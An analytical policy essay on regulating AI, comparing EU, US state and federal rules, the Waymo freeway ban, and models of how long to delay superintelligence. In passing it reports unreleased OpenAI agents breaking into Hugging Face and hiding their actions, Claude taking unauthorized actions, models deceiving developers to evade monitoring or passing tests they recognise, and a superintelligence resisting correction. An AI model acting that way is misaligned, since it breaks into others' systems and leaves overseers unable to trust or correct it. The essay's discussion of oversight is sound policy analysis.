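The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems mainly by use. It counts a system as high-risk if it helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or a public benefit, or if it is a safety component in a product such as a lift or a medical device. The supplier must look for risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for errors and bias, keep records and automatic logs, and design the system so that a person can overrule or stop it. Before selling the system, the supplier must show that it meets these requirements. The Dutch program that gave parents without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores would probably have counted as high-risk, and a check for bias might have caught the fault years earlier.

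Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. But the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for compliance, and many companies had lobbied for more time. The EU therefore passed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties will now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

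The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Governments can bring in a narrow ban fairly quickly because nobody needs a technical standard to recognise the offence, whereas specifying how accurate a hiring program has to be takes much longer.

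The Act treats general-purpose models separately. Since August 2025, developers of the largest models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that explains these duties lists loss of control as one of the risks. The rules most relevant to superintelligence therefore took effect more than two years before the rules on loans and hiring will. But the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This is a large gap, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face were unreleased models in a test.

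### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | In force from | Who has the main duties | What they must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | a safety framework, and serious incidents within 15 days |
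| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | a safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | start of 2027 | large frontier developers | much as in the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company with these duties.

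In a safety framework, a company states how it will test its models and what it will do if they turn out to be dangerous. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish one. Publication lets outsiders notice when a company breaks its promises, but it doesn't stop the company from changing them, so a publication requirement wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

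How a law defines an incident matters at least as much as the deadline for reporting it. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so lawyers could dispute whether the law required OpenAI to report it. SB 53 does require the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

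California may soon go much further. In the autumn its governor recommended giving the state power to shut down a model in an emergency, putting major developers under continuous outside evaluation, and capping the computing power a company can devote to AI that does AI research. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the recommendations go to a legislature that returns on December 7, and that the incoming governor has promised to follow through. The state's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks.

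### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee makes sure the problems get fixed. Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems. On paper, the accord covers work inside the laboratory better than the European Act does, because it applies during training.

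But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." The White House's AI task force has since told frontier developers to hire their outside auditors by December 31, so at least one of the promises will be easy to check.

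*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals in Congress for binding AI rules, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | independent organisations | block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
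| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | government evaluators inside the companies | set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with the route to superintelligence. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, and the government could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The bill is still much less restrictive than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028, and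 the AI Futures Project expects AI that can take over AI research in 2027.

A bill can also fail to cover the event that inspired it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down and report incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in met neither condition.

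Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects them to struggle to enact these bills. Trump could veto any of them, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far.

### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are probably the best example of a government learning to manage a dangerous narrow system. Waymo, the leading operator, compared its record with that of average human drivers in the same cities. Over more than 270 million miles without a driver, up to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer crashes that caused an injury, a reduction of 82%. The actual numbers follow from those two figures:

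crashes expected from human drivers ≈ 841 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1,026

crashes involving Waymo ≈ 1,026 − 841 = 185

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a reduction of 95%, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A rate based on three crashes is much less certain than one based on 185. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

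The company calculated these figures itself, but American regulators require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, and published its findings as *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

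A good average can hide a specific fault. Waymo's cars, for example, kept driving into closed construction zones. The company paused freeway rides in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and filed a federal report describing more than a dozen such incidents. It then resumed the rides. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass police cars holding back traffic in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

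On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it could show that it had fixed the problem. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV acted before anyone had died, and despite Waymo's good overall record, over a fault that the company had already tried to repair.

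Narayanan and Kapoor use Waymo as an example of a careful company doing well. The example is still fair, but a regulator had to stop Waymo in November.

### What would be missing with a superintelligence

Several things made this possible. Waymo's failures happened on public roads, where anyone could film them. Its cars could be compared with human drivers. The DMV could restrict one part of the service and leave taxis running on city streets, and Waymo could change the software in every car. The June repair failed, but the failure did little enough harm that everyone could try again.

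A government could keep some of its rules for present-day AI when regulating superintelligence. It could still require permits and incident reports, and limit the kinds of work a system may do.

Regulators of a superintelligence could not count on seeing its failures. A car doesn't hide that it is in a construction zone, but the OpenAI agents tried to hide what they were doing, and a superintelligence would presumably be much better at it. Regulators would also have no baseline like the average human driver. They can compare a self-driving car's crashes with people's because both drive the same roads, but nobody knows the normal rate of mistakes in work that no person can do or check.

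Statistics would also be less helpful for superintelligence. Waymo's 185 crashes were mostly separate events, so they help predict how many crashes to expect over the next million miles. They are of little use for estimating the chance of a software fault that makes the whole fleet fail on the same day. Copies of one program can share a mistake, and three cars entering the same closed road is a mild example. Copies of a superintelligence would run on the same weights, and if they worked together, a shared flaw might first appear as one enormous failure after a long period with no failures.

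Most importantly, a car does not resist a recall, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to prevent its own correction if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about why AI seeks power. Regulators would then have no second chance like the one in November, when they could act on the failure of the June repair. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that weaker agents will misbehave first and give regulators practice. That is plausible, but regulators will get the practice only if their rules cover those agents, and a law can easily leave them out, as the AI Kill Switch Act does.

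### Which rules serve both purposes

Policies differ a good deal in how much they help with each problem.

| Policy | Effect on present harms | Effect on the risk from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, outside audits, whistleblower protection | reduces them | reduces it, if the rules cover unreleased models |
| Rules on hiring and credit tools | reduces them | almost none |
| Open release of model weights | spreads power and lets outsiders study the models, but also helps criminals | makes a dangerous system harder to contain |

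Whistleblower protection needs the least adapting for superintelligence. Engineers need the same protection from being fired whether they report a biased benefits program or a model that hides its reasoning. This protection may matter even more for superintelligence, because so much of the evidence stays inside a few companies.

Auditing different kinds of AI can take quite different skills. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed a biased hospital program by comparing its scores with how ill the patients were. An auditor of a frontier model has to try to get it to misbehave and work out whether it has detected that it is being tested. Both auditors need access, independence and someone who will act on what they find.

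An audit law can also leave out either present-day harms or catastrophic risk. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, noted in a paper she co-wrote in September that industry proposals for audits mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She also warns that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools to back them up. California's DMV had such a tool because it could withdraw permission to drive on freeways.

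Rules on hiring and credit tools deserve support for their own sake, and they would give a regulator some useful experience. But a company could obey all of them while training a superintelligence.

The two aims conflict most over open release, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Once strangers have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them the way Waymo could recall 3,900 cars, and anyone with a copy can train the safeguards out of it. A government can still allow a release after delaying it for a year, but it cannot undo one it has allowed. This seems a good reason to keep releasing the weights of weaker models and to hold back the strongest until outsiders have tested them, though the delay leaves power with the companies that already have it.

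Some rules, such as a cap on the computing power that a company gives to automated AI research, would do little for people harmed by AI today, like someone denied a loan by an AI system. Such a cap may be the most urgent rule of all, but a legislator who puts present-day AI first would naturally leave it until later. Wiblin thinks that limits on recursive self-improvement must be in place within nine months at most, or they may come too late. Present-day AI and superintelligence mostly call for the same ways of finding out what AI companies are doing, but the activities that need to be stopped overlap much less.

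### Does one fear crowd out the other?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to it. The editorial assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other. Researchers have tested this assumption, at least for the public's attention.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had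 rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group. A negative number in the last three rows would be a sign of crowding out.

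| What people rated | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, about three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they adjusted for this. After the adjustment, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 are clearly different from zero. The drop of 0.42 falls just short of that. It did not appear again in the third study, which was larger and whose estimate has an uncertainty range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop that big. In every group, people thought AI was more capable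 of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against a strong version of the claim about the public, but much weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but a committee can't hold two hearings in the same hour, and an agency that hires a specialist in biological weapons may have no money left for one in discrimination law. The participants also read a few headlines once, which is quite different from years of news coverage.

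The evidence from government action so far is mixed. The three state laws are mainly about catastrophic risk, and the White House Accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats but not discrimination. Europe delayed its rules on hiring and credit, though because of late standards and pressure from business rather than fear of superintelligence. But the newest European ban covers fake nude pictures, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that combined rules for frontier models with a duty to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI. A proper test of the claim would compare hearings, budgets and research grants before and after fear of superintelligence surged in September 2026.

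Talking about present harms may even be the better way to get people to care about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote before the break-ins of 2026, which were both a present harm and a warning, and which gave Congress a reason to act.

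### What the two camps agree on

The joint statement of November 2025 came out of a workshop where writers from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* about the next few years. They were surprised to find hardly any. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then wrote the first draft of the statement, which appeared in Asterisk.

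Most of the policies that both sides support would help with both problems. They agree that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should test models during training as well as at the end. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, freedom for outside researchers to study models without fear of being sued, and enough experts in government to follow what the companies are doing. Both sides think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it too.

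The two sides could agree on so much because they put off the hardest question, which is how soon "strong AGI" might arrive. They used the term for AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both accepted that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI could come only from long experience in the real world, which would slow its arrival. *AI 2027* predicts that AI research will speed up dramatically once AI does it.

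Part of the statement now looks wrong. Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but a year after the statement, Claude had done much of the work on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* camp agreed "only barely". If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, the period in which both camps would recommend the same laws is nearly over, and most of those laws have not passed.

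## Whether delay is worth its cost

Slowing AI development would give legislators more time to pass those laws and researchers more time to work on alignment. It would also postpone any benefits of superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could have saved all of them, a year's delay would lead to roughly as many deaths as the Second World War.

### A break-even calculation

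Suppose that superintelligence would either kill everyone or immediately end all deaths, and count only people now alive. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year:

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7%

A year's delay loses those 60 million lives, but it saves 82 million lives on average for each percentage point it takes off the chance of extinction. The delay therefore saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it cuts that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%.

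The threshold is lower when the danger is high, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone, reducing that chance by about 0.4 percentage points is enough to justify the delay. Someone who puts the danger at 1% could accept a wait of at most 16 months, and only if it removed the danger completely.

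Other assumptions move the threshold much further.

| Assumption | Cut in the chance of extinction that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would end all deaths | 0.7 points |
| It would prevent half of them | 0.4 points |
| It would prevent a tenth of them | 0.07 points |
| It would end all deaths, and also remove a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 0.8 points |
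| Only the survival of a healthy 20-year-old counts | about 0.07 points |
| Only the survival of an 80-year-old counts | about 5 points |

For the average person, 0.7 is probably too high. Superintelligence would not prevent every death, and the AI of 2026 may lead to some of the same cures without it. New medicines take years to reach patients, but delaying superintelligence by a year would still make its cures arrive a year later, and people would go on dying for that extra year.

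A second year of delay usually achieves less than the first, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. Suppose the chance of extinction starts at 10% and each year of work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The first year cuts the chance by 2 percentage points, the second by 1.6, the fifth by 0.8 and the sixth by less than 0.7, so the best delay in this example is five years. About 300 million people would die during the delay, while the expected toll from extinction would fall by about 550 million.

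The longest waits make sense when safety research is making steady but moderate progress. If each year's work removed only a twentieth of the danger, the first year would lower the risk by half a percentage point, and waiting would not be worth it. If each year's work removed nine tenths of the danger, waiting two years would be enough.

### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated how much is lost by delaying space settlement if people who might live in the distant future count as much as people alive now. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

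Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years, which is 1% of that time. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance by at least a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

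This assumes that creating additional happy people is good. Many philosophers instead hold some version of a person-affecting view, which considers only how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view would have to balance safety against speed, because people now alive could die of old age before the benefits arrived.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

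Bostrom (2026) worked out that balance more than twenty years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest model gives people a choice between superintelligence now and never. They have 40 years left on average without it, and about 1,400 years with it if it reduces everyone's yearly chance of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life when

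(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Few people, however, propose to wait for ever. Even Yudkowsky and Soares expect that somebody could eventually build superintelligence safely. Bostrom's next model therefore asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the danger. The best wait is

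*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the chance of extinction if people launch superintelligence today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once.

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 2.5% by dividing 1 by 40, the average remaining years of life. That rate would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. An average of 40 remaining years doesn't imply that one person in 40 dies each year, because most people are young and will die several decades from now. The table compares the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives for a death rate of 1%, which allows for people now alive getting older.

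| Chance of extinction today | Share of it that research removes each year | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait at a 1% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 8.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 17 years |

Bostrom's general pattern still holds, but a wait of a few months can become several years. Discounting the future also lengthens many waits, because it reduces the value of living for centuries more than the harm of dying soon. If the danger starts at 50% and research removes 1% of it a year, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch immediately when there is no discounting, but to wait 29 years when the discount rate is 3%.

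Bostrom's more elaborate model separates delay before AGI exists from delay afterwards. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI itself, he expects a few weeks or months of very fast progress on safety, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before using it widely, usually for months or a few years.

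Bostrom adds that developers should use test results to decide when to end the pause. In his model, a system's chance of failing a test equals its actual level of danger, so the riskiest systems fail repeatedly. But a misaligned system that recognised the tests would keep passing, and developers who followed his rule would release it early.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". That description fits its advice about the years before AGI, but its advice about the pause is more cautious than anything AI companies have promised. Bostrom also says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because he leaves out future generations. He admits that the best date differs from person to person, since the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable.

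### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economist Charles Jones starts from income rather than lifespan. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the gain. If the chance is 2%, the loss is 12%, and people should switch the AI off. Jones made up both probabilities. Nobody knows the real one, and a small change in it reverses the answer.

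The answer also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2 or more, no amount of money can raise well-being above a certain ceiling. Jones calculated the largest one-off chance of extinction that people should accept for each of three benefits.

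| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited wealth at once | Growth of 10% a year and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, but doubling the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years justifies a great deal. The value of a longer life isn't capped in the way the value of wealth is, because each extra year is worth about as much as the last. The median researcher in Grace's survey gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. With γ at 2, that is slightly more risk than growth alone justifies, but well within what growth and much longer lives would justify together. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether medical advances would make lives that much longer.

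Jones compares using AI with giving it up, and leaves out the safety that people could gain by waiting. This leads to his oddest result, that people who discount the future very little should accept a chance of extinction above 90% if AI would halve the death rate. His reason is that giving up AI would shorten the lives of every later generation. In 2003 Bostrom gave later generations just as much weight but concluded that safety comes first, because he was considering a delay, which takes away only the beginning of a very long future.

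Jones's limits are therefore a reasonable way to judge the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose, but a poor way to judge a pause. Houlden (2024) added safety progress to Jones's model and, after correcting an error in his code in 2025, found that pausing was the better choice in some cases.

The difference between Bostrom's two papers comes mostly from whose lives count. Even if only people now alive count, a delay of several years is worthwhile on fairly ordinary assumptions. For example, if the danger is 10% and research removes a tenth of it each year, people should wait four years. Whether research would reduce the danger that quickly depends on the kind of delay and on what people do with the time.

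### Five proposals

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, but none did. The more recent proposals come mostly from people who build AI or used to build it.

| Proposal | What it would slow | For how long | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | at least six months | the calendar |
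| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | nothing yet | not stated | not stated |
| Amodei, September 2026 | growth in the capabilities of frontier models | ideally a year or two | adequate safeguards, which outside evaluators would confirm |
| Amodei, November 2026 | use of a new frontier model to build the next one | 60 to 90 days for each model | the calendar, unless an agency extended the wait |
| *AI 2040: Plan A*, 2026 | the arrival of superintelligence | about ten years | the scenario's target date of 2040 |

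The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that becomes necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures from employees of the leading companies. The signatories included Amodei and Pachocki, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. The letter was easy to sign because people could support building these tools without agreeing on when to use them.

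Amodei's November proposal is much more specific. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he also wants companies to meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance their models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on its successor, though the model may do safety research in the meantime.

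A waiting period slows development little while people still do most of the work, because they can carry on with the previous model. It matters more as models help build their successors faster. If each new model has to wait 90 days before it helps build the next, at most about four handovers can happen a year. Twenty handovers would take a minimum of about five years with a 90-day wait, a little over three years with a 60-day wait, and nine months with Anthropic's 14-day wait.

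Four handovers a year could still be very fast. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that Amodei's waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that AI research should use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. With a nine-month wait, twenty handovers would take at least 15 years.

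The project has three other suggestions for the United States:

- Companies would temporarily use all their computing power to serve customers, which would stop frontier training.
- They would use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
- Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

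The monthly limit sounds very high. It comes from an example in which going at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and the new rules reduce that chance to about 40%. Under the break-even test, a cut of 35 percentage points would justify decades of delay. The project chose 40% because it thought the United States could not go slower alone and still stay ahead of China.

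*Plan A* assumes that the United States and China cooperate. In the scenario, their governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. The project also describes a longer alternative, Plan S, which Daniel Kokotajlo has said might be even better.

### What the time would be for

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying alignment with them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

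The research on the 2026 break-ins supports Amodei. Anthropic could run its experiments on Mythos 5 only because it had a model capable of breaking into real systems. But he is too dismissive of the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Governments could have used that time to work on reporting rules, whistleblower protection and outside audits, none of which needed a more capable model.

So far companies have used delays largely for security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and let each team return to its old work only after it met security criteria. By November, according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security.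 Better security makes it harder to steal a model and harder for the model to escape, but it does not give the model the right goals.

A company can also use Amodei's argument to put off slowing down indefinitely. If researchers learn more from the models of 2026 than they did from those of 2023, they will presumably learn still more from the models of 2028. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both think late delays are worth more than early ones, partly because more capable AI can help with the research. An early pause can also waste public support, since people who see no benefit from it may refuse another.

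If AI takes over AI research, the most valuable time to slow down could last only a few months, and a government that starts drafting rules only then will miss it. More capable models may also be able to sabotage the research they help with. The sensible course is to prepare the rules early and specify what would bring them into force, such as a model passing a set score on tests of AI research.

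Even then, somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough for the company to continue. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably make this judgment case by case. They fear that under Amodei's proposal, companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

People who want a much longer delay often also hope to use it to raise human intelligence. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares hope to use genetic engineering to produce more intelligent people, who could then solve alignment. In a discussion of *Plan A*, one reader made a similar case for Plan S. Kokotajlo replied that raising the intelligence of the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years. He added that unusually clever people might build superintelligence sooner.

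### Chips and ideas would accumulate

During a pause in training, chip production and research would continue, and developers could use the accumulated chips and ideas when training resumed. Software efficiency has recently doubled about every nine months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in a two-year pause. If the supply of chips also tripled, developers could resume with nearly 20 times the effective computing power. Bostrom warns that such a leap could be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would not have had a chance to adapt to the models in between.

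This is a good argument against a pause that covers only the largest training runs. But the leap would take AI roughly to where it would have been without the pause, and people would have had two more years to prepare. Researchers would probably also develop ideas more slowly, since they need to train models to test them. However, people would lose the chance to learn from each intermediate model, which matters most to those who rely on early warnings, as OpenAI, Kapoor and Narayanan do.

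Pacing avoids most of the problem, because developers keep releasing models. *Plan A* also proposes holding back better algorithms, so that most progress comes from additional computing power. One reader preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which he thought would often gain 15 to 30 years. Chips are easier to monitor than algorithms, but if algorithms improve for long enough, a dangerous model may run on ordinary computers that no government can track.

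### Research would move into secrecy

A limit on AI research could drive it underground or into countries with fewer scruples. Bostrom is particularly worried that exemptions for national security could move the most advanced work from companies to armed forces, which would put more effort into weapons and tell the public less.

Much of the work is already secret, since developers have not released the world's most capable models. A delay that gave outside evaluators access to those models would make the research less secret. Training a frontier model also takes so many chips that a large project would be hard to hide, though how hard depends on how well inspectors can check. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to copy and worse algorithms to steal.

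None of this addresses the worry that armed forces can keep inspectors out of their laboratories. A treaty that exempted those laboratories would give both governments a reason to move their best researchers into them.

People who want a delay also disagree about secrecy. *Plan A* would require companies to make their ideas public. One critic proposed instead that only researchers with security clearance should have access to advanced ideas about AI, much as the United States has restricted knowledge of military radar. Kokotajlo was open to this but thought it would make the dangers harder for the public to judge. Another reader pointed out that if both governments knew a very efficient secret algorithm, each could run it without telling the other. But publishing ideas helps everyone who wants to break the rules. The better choice depends on whether a small group could build superintelligence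 without a large data centre, which nobody knows yet.

### Temporary limits would become permanent

Bostrom compares a government that keeps extending a pause to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. The people in charge may also always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, because others who are will replace them as they grow old. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, but a single international body could put off the decision forever.

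The risk that a pause becomes permanent matters even to someone who cares mainly about future generations. In 2003, Bostrom defined existential catastrophe to include anything that permanently and drastically limits what humanity can become. If giving up superintelligence would do that, a pause with a 1% chance of becoming permanent is justified only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. On that view, even a small chance that a pause never ends is much worse than a ten-year delay, which does almost no harm. Someone who thinks tools could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence would give this risk little weight.

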